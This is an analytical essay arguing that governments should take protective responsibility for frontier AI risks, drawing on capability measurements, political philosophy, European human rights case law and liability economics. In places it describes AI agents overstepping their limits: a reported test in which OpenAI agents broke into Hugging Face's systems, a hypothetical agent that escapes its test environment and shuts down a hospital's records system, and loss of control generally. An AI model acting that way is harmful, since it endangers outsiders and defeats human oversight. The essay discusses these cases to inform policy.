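# Why governments should take responsibility for AI risks, and how they can come to understand them

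## Frontier AI, its developers and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about virology and draft a contract. With access to a browser, an email account or a company's files, it becomes an AI agent, which carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Which models count as frontier AI changes as the technology advances, so *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. The companies that train frontier models are known as their developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known.

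The developer first trains the model on a cluster of many thousands of specialised chips, feeding it an enormous quantity of text, code and images and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) step by step until it predicts such material well. Post-training then fits the model for particular tasks, largely by having it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training. The developer also adds safeguards to stop the model from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions. For example, it may train the model to refuse certain requests or filter its answers. It then releases the model, either as a service it controls or as files that anyone can download.

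Few organisations can pay to train frontier models. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and engineers who can keep such large training runs going are also scarce. Access to the resulting models spreads much faster than the ability to train them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses outside data to estimate that the best freely available models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A capability that one company keeps behind its safeguards today may therefore be available within a year in a model that people can run on their own computers.

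AISI is a government body that tests frontier AI and advises on its risks. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems. It mainly uses evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Some evaluations are lists of questions with known answers. In others, the model tries to break into a simulated computer network, a specialist tries to bypass its safeguards, or researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

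Developers use many models inside the company before the public sees them. This practice, called internal deployment, also includes the use of models that are never released. Outsiders cannot test a model they do not know exists. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that its staff relied on unreleased models in their research.

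### Who would bear the harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In malicious use, people use a model to do harm. In a malfunction, a system acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Systemic risks come from widespread use, which can damage society even when nobody means harm and no system fails. To judge whether governments have a duty to address each risk, it is useful to ask who gets hurt and what they could have done about it.

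Biological weapons are the gravest example of deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons. AISI found that people without a scientific background who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. A feasible written procedure is still a long way from a weapon. But an engineered pathogen could harm anyone it reached, including people who had never used an AI product, and they could do little in advance to protect themselves. They have no say in the safeguards and cannot find out who is asking a model for what.

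Less severe misuse of AI already happens every day, in scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, although there is little systematic data on how often. Careful people can avoid some scams, but they cannot stop a stranger from putting their photograph into a model.

AI agents can also do damage that neither developer nor user wanted, in some cases simply because they are unreliable. ShellBench, a benchmark from a group that includes the University of California, Berkeley, tests agents on personal chores in an environment of emails, calendars, receipts and phishing messages. The leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch story. They recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases in one task, and in another they overlooked that somebody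 had to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases. Most of this harm falls on the user, who can switch the agent off.

The risk is no longer limited to users once an AI agent acts on outsiders. In July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which a highly autonomous system escapes human correction altogether. The World Internet Conference counts this among catastrophic risks and acknowledges that the conditions that could trigger it are still not well enough understood. If it happened, people could not protect themselves by declining to use AI.

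AI could also cause wider social harm without criminal use or a malfunction. AISI reports that over a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. This figure doesn't measure harm, and some of those people may well be better off. AISI describes only early signs of an emotional impact. If dependence on chatbots did turn out to harm people, users would bear most of the harm, and adults could avoid it by not using chatbots. This risk therefore gives the weakest support to the claim that people cannot protect themselves.

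AI can affect the employment of people who never use it. A translator, for example, can lose her clients to an AI model she has never touched. The World Internet Conference lists employment and education among the areas where effects are accumulating gradually. Because the change is gradual, it is hard for any one worker to see it coming in time to retrain.

### How capable the models are

The most widely cited measure of progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR times people on a large set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then calculates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%.

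In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to reporting by The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The length of the tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and at that pace it would grow about tenfold in a year.

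There are good reasons not to read this as "AI can do a week of anyone's job". *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, criticised an earlier edition of the chart because success half the time is weak evidence of reliability, and because the tasks came only from software development. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares the benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google have published about real work inside their companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusts for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools) and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are more than thirty times higher. He attributes much of the gap to the benchmark's need for tasks with clear instructions and answers that a machine can check, both of which real research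 often lacks.

OpenAI's data nevertheless show rapid progress. Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. Performance also varies by type of task, from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. On these figures, agents probably succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person two or three hours, well short of a week. The two measures give task lengths that differ by a factor of ten or more, but both show that the models are much better than they were in spring.

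### AI that helps to build AI

Much of the work these measures cover is work that developers' own staff do, so AI progress on it can help them build the next model faster. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Before that comes a long stage in which people direct the research and AI makes them faster, and the evidence from inside the companies is mostly about this stage.

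METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 with access to internal data and researchers. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain. Employees' estimates were far higher, up to twelve times faster work, but they came from informal polls that METR treated as very weak evidence.

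The estimate of a doubling is open to challenge. METR acknowledged that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the unsigned news site Bot Mutiny, adds that the estimate drops to a factor of 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one of those inputs, so the disagreement remains. Outsiders can do little to settle it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

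There is even more disagreement about how near full recursive self-improvement might be. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. He can point to METR's statement that it saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. However, METR added that its view of such bottlenecks had shifted several times and that it was not confident in the result.

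However, there is a good deal of evidence that the models are weak at the part of research that people still do. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian account of OpenAI's figures. Earlier in 2026, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, though newer models have since appeared.

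The forecast depends heavily on how well AI can judge which research to pursue. Suppose that coding and running experiments take up half of a research team's time, and choosing what to try takes up the other half. If AI did the first half instantly, the team would work twice as fast, and only models that also chose well could speed it up further. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check success immediately, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. People who expect a long delay think this obstacle will persist, while those who expect a short one think it will be overcome as earlier obstacles were, or that a very large number of quick experiments can substitute for good judgment.

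In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that outside observers and policymakers find it difficult to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

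A handful of companies decide how fast frontier AI advances and which safeguards it has, and they hold most of the evidence about both. Many of the people a failure would hurt are not customers of these companies and could not avoid the harm. Do governments owe those people protection, and if so, how could they learn enough to provide it?

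## What it means for a government to be responsible for a risk

Whether governments are responsible for AI risks depends first on what "responsible" means. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a ship's captain to show how many things the word can mean. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he insisted that the winter storms were responsible. A court held him responsible for the deaths.

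The storms could only be responsible in a causal sense, by bringing the harm about. The court's verdict concerned liability, which means having to accept punishment or pay compensation. The law can make people liable for harm they did not cause, as when an employer pays for an accident caused by a driver on the payroll. Hart called the captain's duty to his passengers role-responsibility. It came with his position, and it covered storms and mutinies as well as his own mistakes. (Hart also wrote of responsibility as mental capacity, which matters more for criminal trials than for governments.)

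Someone who holds a role may also have to answer for how they carried it out. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), the philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes this from liability, because a person who must answer may have a good answer. A captain who did everything right would still have to explain why his ship sank, but he might not owe anyone compensation.

To say that governments should take responsibility for AI risks is to say that they should have the job of preventing harm and should answer for how well they do it. This is protective responsibility, a duty to guard people against a danger, whoever causes it. A fire brigade, for example, has to put out fires and explain itself if it arrives late, even though it didn't start them and doesn't pay for the damage. A government's duty to guard against the risks of AI models doesn't make developers any less responsible for those models.

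### The argument

The case for government responsibility can be set out in six steps:

1. Governments owe their people protection from grave dangers that individuals cannot avoid by themselves.
2. Frontier AI poses such dangers.
3. Private arrangements, such as developers' own safety policies, lawsuits and insurance, will not contain these dangers well enough.
4. Governments can reduce the dangers without doing more harm than they prevent.
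5. Therefore governments must act to reduce them.
6. Acting well requires an understanding of the technology, so governments must first learn enough to act well.

Only the first premise is a moral claim. The next three are about how the world works, so a person can accept that governments have a duty to protect and still reject the conclusion. They might expect insurers to pressure developers to be careful, for example, or fear that officials would abuse their power over AI.

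A government is responsible for a risk only if the danger is grave and individuals cannot avoid it. Mountaineering is grave enough, but people can choose not to climb. An engineered pathogen meets both conditions, as does an AI agent that attacks a city's water system. A translator losing her clients to AI is a harder case, because people disagree about whether a state must protect people from losing their livelihoods to competition.

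The word "first" is in the last step because a rule written in ignorance may miss the danger or add a new one. A government can still act before it finishes studying. For example, it can hire testers and require developers to report accidents in the same month.

### Why governments owe protection

The oldest answer comes from social contract theory. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a common power over them live in constant fear of violent death. To escape that fear, they hand a sovereign their right to govern themselves, and they owe it obedience only as long as it can protect them. States still forbid most private use of force. If residents fear what a company is training in a nearby data centre, they may not break in and switch it off. By punishing those who try, the state takes on the job of keeping them safe.

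However, Hobbes's sovereign answers only to God for how well he protects his subjects. John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), described political power as a trust. People hand it over to preserve their lives, liberty and property, and they may take it back from rulers who betray that purpose. Locke therefore gives a reason for governments to answer to the public for the protective role that Hobbes argued they should have.

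The obvious objection to the idea of a social contract is that people never agreed to one. David Hume argued in 1748 that staying in a country no more shows consent to its government than staying on a ship shows that a man who was carried aboard asleep accepts the captain's authority. Many modern contract theorists concede that no actual agreement was made and ask instead what terms free people could reasonably accept. Such people would have little reason to accept a state that taxes and polices them but ignores a threat to all their lives.

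In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argues that we have special responsibilities to people whose interests are especially vulnerable to our choices, even without a contract. This is why a parent owes a child more than a passer-by does. On this view, developers have the first duty, because their decisions determine whether a model has working safeguards. But the public is also vulnerable to what governments decide, since only a government can force an unwilling company to run a test or delay a release. A government that can do more therefore has a greater duty, which matters when the developer and the victim are in different countries.

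Another argument is that a company releasing a model with even a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to. But a strict rule against endangering people without their consent would forbid driving. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving fits this exception because drivers endanger one another but all benefit from being able to travel.

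Frontier AI fits this model badly, because a few companies impose risks on everyone else without facing similar risks in return. The public may well gain a lot too, through new medicines or cheaper services, but a company that profits from the risk is a poor judge of whether the exchange is fair to the people who bear it. An elected government has a better claim to decide. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, took this position in November 2026, when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But people in other countries, who may face the same risk, have no say in electing that government.

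### The libertarian reply

Libertarians think the first premise gives governments far too large a role. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), defended only a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In his view, no one has a right to force others to meet a person's need, however grave. A duty to protect people from whatever they cannot avoid could also justify almost any intervention, since officials would decide what counts as unavoidable.

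But even Nozick's minimal state has to deal with much of what people fear from frontier AI. Releasing a pathogen is an act of violence, and breaking into a hospital's computers violates its property rights. Nozick also accepted that a state may forbid some risky activities before anyone gets hurt, as long as it compensates people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as an epileptic who may no longer drive but might never have had an accident. An AI developer probably would not qualify for compensation, because Nozick had in mind people barred from ordinary activities, and training a frontier model is not an ordinary activity.

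The libertarian reply succeeds against some wider versions of the premise. On this view, competition violates nobody's rights, so the translator has no claim against the developer or the state, and the state may not stop adults from confiding in a chatbot. For the gravest risks, the dispute is about when the state should step in. Libertarians generally prefer to let people act and make them pay for any damage, which works only if the damage is small enough to pay for. The premise is therefore easiest to defend if it covers violence, intrusion and large-scale accidents and leaves the other social effects of AI to ordinary politics.

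### What the law already requires

In Europe, part of the first premise is already law. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states including the United Kingdom, requires them to protect everyone's right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that this duty includes some protection from private individuals.

The leading case is *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and after months of disturbing incidents, many of which the police knew about, he shot Ahmet and killed the boy's father. The Court held that a state violates Article 2 if the authorities "knew or ought to have known" at the time that a third party's crimes posed a real and immediate risk to the lives of identified people, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers that might have avoided it. The Court rejected the British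 government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count. But it also said that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the police, and the Osmans lost this part of their case because the police had never had enough evidence that the teacher was about to kill.

*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) is closer to the problem of technological risk. In 1991 experts warned the authorities that methane could explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, with slum houses just below it. The authorities did not install the ventilation that might have prevented it. Two years later the gas exploded, and the landslide that followed killed 39 people, nine of them relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. The Court found a violation of Article 2 even though nobody could have named the victims in advance. It was enough that the authorities knew or ought to have known that people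 living near the tip were in danger. The Court added that states need rules on the licensing, safe operation and supervision of dangerous activities, and that the public has a right to information. It applied these principles to private activities as well as public ones.

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland* (2024) extended protective duties to climate change, a slower and more diffuse danger. An association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about it, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The Court found a violation of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, partly because Switzerland had not set a measurable limit on its emissions. Switzerland's small share of the world's emissions did not excuse it. States kept wide discretion over how to cut emissions, but much less over whether to cut them.

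By contrast, the American Constitution generally does not require the government to protect people from one another. In *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, Joshua. They recorded their suspicions but left him at home. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the county had not violated the Constitution, because the due process clause only limits what the state itself may do to people. The Court recognised an exception for people in state custody, such as prisoners, because being held prevents them from looking after themselves.

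Even so, American governments have ample power to protect people from AI. In *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*, Trooper Sanders (2026), who runs a nonprofit on AI safety at state level, points out that the Constitution leaves states broad authority over public health and safety, and that people turn to state and local officials first when trouble comes. Legislatures can also create duties by statute. After *DeShaney*, however, an American whom the government fails to protect usually has to seek a remedy through legislation or elections. The United States differs from Europe mostly in who can hold the government accountable for that failure.

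### Why ignorance is not always a defence

The phrase "ought to have known" holds a government to what a reasonably diligent authority would have known. This matters for AI because, if only actual knowledge counted, a government could avoid its duty by never asking what a new model can do.

The Court applied this in *Brincat v Malta* (2014), a case brought by shipyard workers who had handled asbestos and by the family of one who had died. Malta argued that it had not understood the danger at the time. The judges looked at the scientific research available then and concluded that the government knew or ought to have known of the danger by the early 1970s. In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), about decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples, the Court went further. It held that scientific uncertainty about the effect on any one resident's health did not remove the duty to protect,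 and that an important part of that duty was to investigate the risk and work out how serious it was. This is very close to the sixth step of the argument.

What officials ought to know is harder to determine when a private company holds the evidence. The Maltese government could have read medical journals, but no government can read about an unreleased model that its developer has told nobody about. A court should not use hindsight to blame officials for missing it. However, if the government has never asked for a law that would let it see such evidence, its ignorance is partly its own choice. Under *Öneryıldız*, a lack of proper rules for a dangerous activity can itself be part of the violation, so not having the legal powers is not a complete defence.

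None of these cases was about AI, and how well they apply depends on the risk. They would apply most clearly if a state institute warned ministers that a particular AI agent was attacking hospital networks and the ministers did nothing. Biological misuse is less certain, because no one can say who will attempt an attack or when, and a court might not find the risk "immediate". Existing law is hardest to apply to loss of control. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the judges could rely on decades of climate science and on targets that governments had accepted in treaties, and nothing comparable exists for AI that escapes human correction.

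A government can have a duty to address a risk even when courts are reluctant to find that it violated one. Judges decide whether a state failed particular people, usually after the harm has happened, and they are wary of setting national policy. A government deciding what to do about a possible catastrophe has to weigh how bad it would be and how likely it is, and it can act before the danger is immediate.

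### What the Joint Committee concluded

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses and several parties, has already applied human rights standards to AI law. It opened an inquiry in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee concluded that gaps in existing law mean people can be harmed by AI and get no redress.

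The Committee concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. It objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often know less and can do less to prevent harm. It wanted the duty to prevent harm to fall on whoever is best able to do so, which is close to Goodin's principle.

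The Committee called for an AI Bill that would give everyone in the supply chain duties in proportion to their role and the risk, and for an independent regulator. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the regulator could keep a system off the market or order its withdrawal. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to AISI, which now depends on their voluntary cooperation. The Committee also wanted to prohibit very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade human control, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*.

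The evidence for these proposals is uneven. Discrimination and intrusive surveillance are already happening, which supports the case for better remedies however frontier AI develops. The proposed ban, however, depends on a forecast. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, witnesses warned the Committee that nobody can fully understand or predict how large language models behave, and the Committee could also point to the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. This supports concern about control, but it does not show what Parliament should prohibit. There was also disagreement about whether new law was needed. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the Committee that it did not consider the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation".

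The Committee's chair, Alex Sobel, criticised the government for waiting to see what happens. He argued that in a field moving this fast, waiting does not build the ability to deal with the risks and only means recognising them late, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. The government's response promised to keep the existing framework under review but did not commit it to an AI Bill, a new regulator or legal powers for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

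A second parliamentary committee, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has proposed how to divide the protective role within government. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The public would then know whom to question after a failure. For instance, if AISI had clearly warned of a risk, ministers could not blame AISI for their decision to accept it.

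### A hospital disabled from abroad

Suppose an American developer is testing a new AI agent internally. The agent escapes the test environment and disables the records system of a hospital in Leeds. The hospital has to divert ambulances and cancel operations, and two patients die. The agent caused the harm, and the developer may be liable for it. The families also want to know which government should have protected the patients.

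The British government owes the patients the most. Under Article 2, it must have rules requiring hospitals, public or private, to take proper steps to protect patients' lives. This duty applies whoever attacks the hospital, so it covers backups and emergency procedures that would help just as much against a criminal gang. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the government has promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen security rules for essential services such as health and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If ministers had left hospitals exposed after a specific warning about such agents, the case would look a lot like *Öneryıldız*.

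Britain has much less control over the agent itself. If nobody outside the company knew that the agent existed, the families would struggle to show that British officials ought to have known of the risk. They might argue that Britain should have required companies to share information about dangerous tests as a condition of selling there. But that requirement would not bind a company that did not sell in Britain.

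The American government could inspect the company or stop the test, but it owes the patients very little in law. After *DeShaney*, even an American patient would find it hard to claim a constitutional right to protection, and a patient in Leeds has a weaker case still. The International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. But the United States would owe that duty to Britain rather than to the patients, and Britain would have to show that American officials knew. Britain also weakened its own position in 2021 by stating that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule of this kind for cyberspace.

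The European Convention would not help much if the countries were reversed. In *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), young people in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of other countries as well as their own. The Strasbourg court rejected the claims against the other countries because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. On that reasoning, patients in New York would find it very difficult to bring a human rights claim against Britain for failing to control a developer in London.

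The moral arguments lead to different conclusions in this case. For Hobbes and Locke, a government owes protection to the people under its authority, so the American government would owe the patients in Leeds little beyond a general duty not to harm them. Under Goodin's principle, it would owe them protection, because they were more vulnerable to American decisions about the test than to anything the British government could do. In a later essay, *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), he treats states' duties to their own citizens as a convenient way of dividing up duties that people owe to everyone. That arrangement fails when a person's own state cannot provide the protection and another state can.

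Goodin's argument is stronger, at least where the host government can prevent a grave harm at modest cost. But a moral duty to foreigners does little to protect them if they cannot vote in American elections or sue in American courts, so their own government has to negotiate for them. Burnham has proposed an international agreement under which developers would be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn of the risks. Under such an agreement, the hospital in Leeds might have received a warning in time to disconnect its systems.

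## Why companies, courts and insurers may not be enough

If the hospital in Leeds could sue the developer and win, the developer would have good reason to test its next agent more carefully. Its customers might also leave, and its insurer might raise its premium. If these pressures are strong enough, the third premise of the argument is false, and governments can leave the risks of frontier AI to companies, courts and insurers.

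Companies, courts and insurers may not be enough, mainly because much of the harm from an AI failure would fall on people who had no say in the decisions that led to it. Economists call this an externality. A developer that skips a month of safety testing reaches the market a month earlier, while strangers bear most of the added risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil calls this externality the core policy problem of frontier AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

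Markets deal better with harm to customers than with harm to other people. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), the legal economist Steven Shavell points out that customers who fully understand a product's risks will pay less for a risky one, so its maker has a reason to make it safer even without lawsuits. A business whose AI agent pays bills twice can cancel its subscription, but patients at a hospital attacked by an agent can't put that pressure on the agent's maker, because they aren't its customers.

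### When lawsuits work

Under strict liability, a company pays whenever its activity causes harm. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Safety regulation sets requirements before anyone gets hurt. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever caused the harm can pay for it, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

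Liability mostly makes better use of knowledge than regulation does. A developer knows far better than any official what its model's weaknesses are and which of them would be cheap to fix. If it expects to pay for accidents, it will use that knowledge without waiting for instructions. Shavell worked this out mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In the model, a regulator that cannot tell dangerous companies from safe ones has to set one standard for all of them. Its best choice is the standard that suits a company of average risk, which is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones.

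But governments also know things that developers do not. Shavell extends the model to a regulator that has information about the danger that companies lack, and finds that regulation can then correct companies' tendency to underestimate it. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), American government scientists use classified data to assess what AI models can contribute to chemical and biological weapons, and the National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. A developer without access to such data may not realise how useful a particular answer would be to a weapons programme.

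Regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. A company can lose no more than it owns, so any harm beyond that amount costs it nothing extra. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, for example, though a developer can compensate a hospital for a week of cancelled operations.

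Victims may also be unable to sue because they can't trace the harm to whoever caused it. Shavell had in mind pollution, where it can be hard to trace an illness to one factory. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn whether the attacker had used a model, especially one running on the attacker's own computer. Weil expects that victims will often be able to trace AI harms to a specific system, unlike the harms of climate change, where nobody can trace a flood to one power station's emissions. This is plausible for an agent running on its developer's servers, which keep records of what it did.

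Liability is somewhat cheaper to run than regulation. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits consume a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that victims receive. But those costs arise only when an accident happens, whereas a regulator must pay its inspectors every year. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers to supervise, the difference is probably too small to determine which system is better.

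There is a good case for relying on liability for everyday accidents. But in a catastrophe, the developer's inability to pay matters more than its better knowledge, because damages that nobody could collect give it no reason to use that knowledge. Shavell himself concluded that activities that pose significant health or environmental hazards should generally face direct regulation.

### A precaution that a company would refuse

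As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $500bn of harm, and a precaution costing $1bn a year would cut that chance to 0.2%. Expected harm (probability times damage) would fall from $5bn a year to $1bn, so society would be $3bn a year better off after the cost of the precaution.

Now suppose that the developer is worth $50bn, the most a court could take from it. The precaution would cut its expected annual payout from $0.5bn (1% of $50bn) to $0.1bn (0.2% of $50bn). That would save $0.4bn a year but cost $1bn, so the developer declines. If victims had only an even chance of bringing a suit, it would save just $0.2bn.

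In Shavell's model, society wants to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. The company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*q* min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is what the company owns. It takes the right amount of care only if victims always sue and it can always pay for the full harm.

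A negligence rule would not change the result. Even if taking the precaution freed the developer from all liability, the developer would save only the $0.5bn it would otherwise expect to pay.

The company's size matters. At these odds, a developer worth more than $125bn would buy the precaution, and investors value the largest developers at several times that. But a developer's value could collapse after a disaster, long before the courts decided what it owed. The gap also returns if the possible harm is larger. If it were $10tn, a company worth $1tn would pay up to $8bn for the same reduction in risk, while society would benefit from spending up to $80bn.

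A rule requiring the precaution would secure the $3bn gain, provided the regulator knew enough to write it. Shavell finds that regulation and liability usually work best together. The rule guarantees a minimum of care, and the threat of lawsuits pushes companies with unusually dangerous products to do more, so the minimum can be lower than it would need to be without lawsuits. However, if companies own very little compared with the harm they could do, liability adds nothing and only the rule makes them take care.

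### Competition between developers

The companies Shavell considers each decide alone, but AI developers also compete with each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is given a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

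Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team that takes slightly less care is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. In equilibrium these effects balance, so no team can do better by changing its own level of safety.

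If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and *µ* is the range of possible capabilities. A larger *µ* means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners. The following table applies the paper's formulas with *µ* set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | Chance of disaster if every team knows all capabilities |
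|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% |

More rivals and more hostility between them make disaster more likely. In this example, disaster is also more likely when teams know one another's capabilities, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. That is a reason not to tell rivals how close they are, but it doesn't apply to telling a government in confidence.

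When no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, all of them choose the same level of safety. The most capable team wins, as it would if they were all careful, but the risk of disaster is greater. A safety standard that bound every team could therefore remove the danger without changing the winner.

The model assumes a single race with one decisive winner, and it leaves out customers, courts and governments. Real developers release new models every few months and can lose customers over a scandal long before anyone wins. Safety work can also help a company compete, since businesses want agents that follow instructions. The model's percentages are therefore not estimates of the actual odds of a disaster. The model should still worry anyone relying on liability. Its teams already treat a disaster as a total loss for themselves and skimp on safety anyway, so higher damages would not make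 them more careful.

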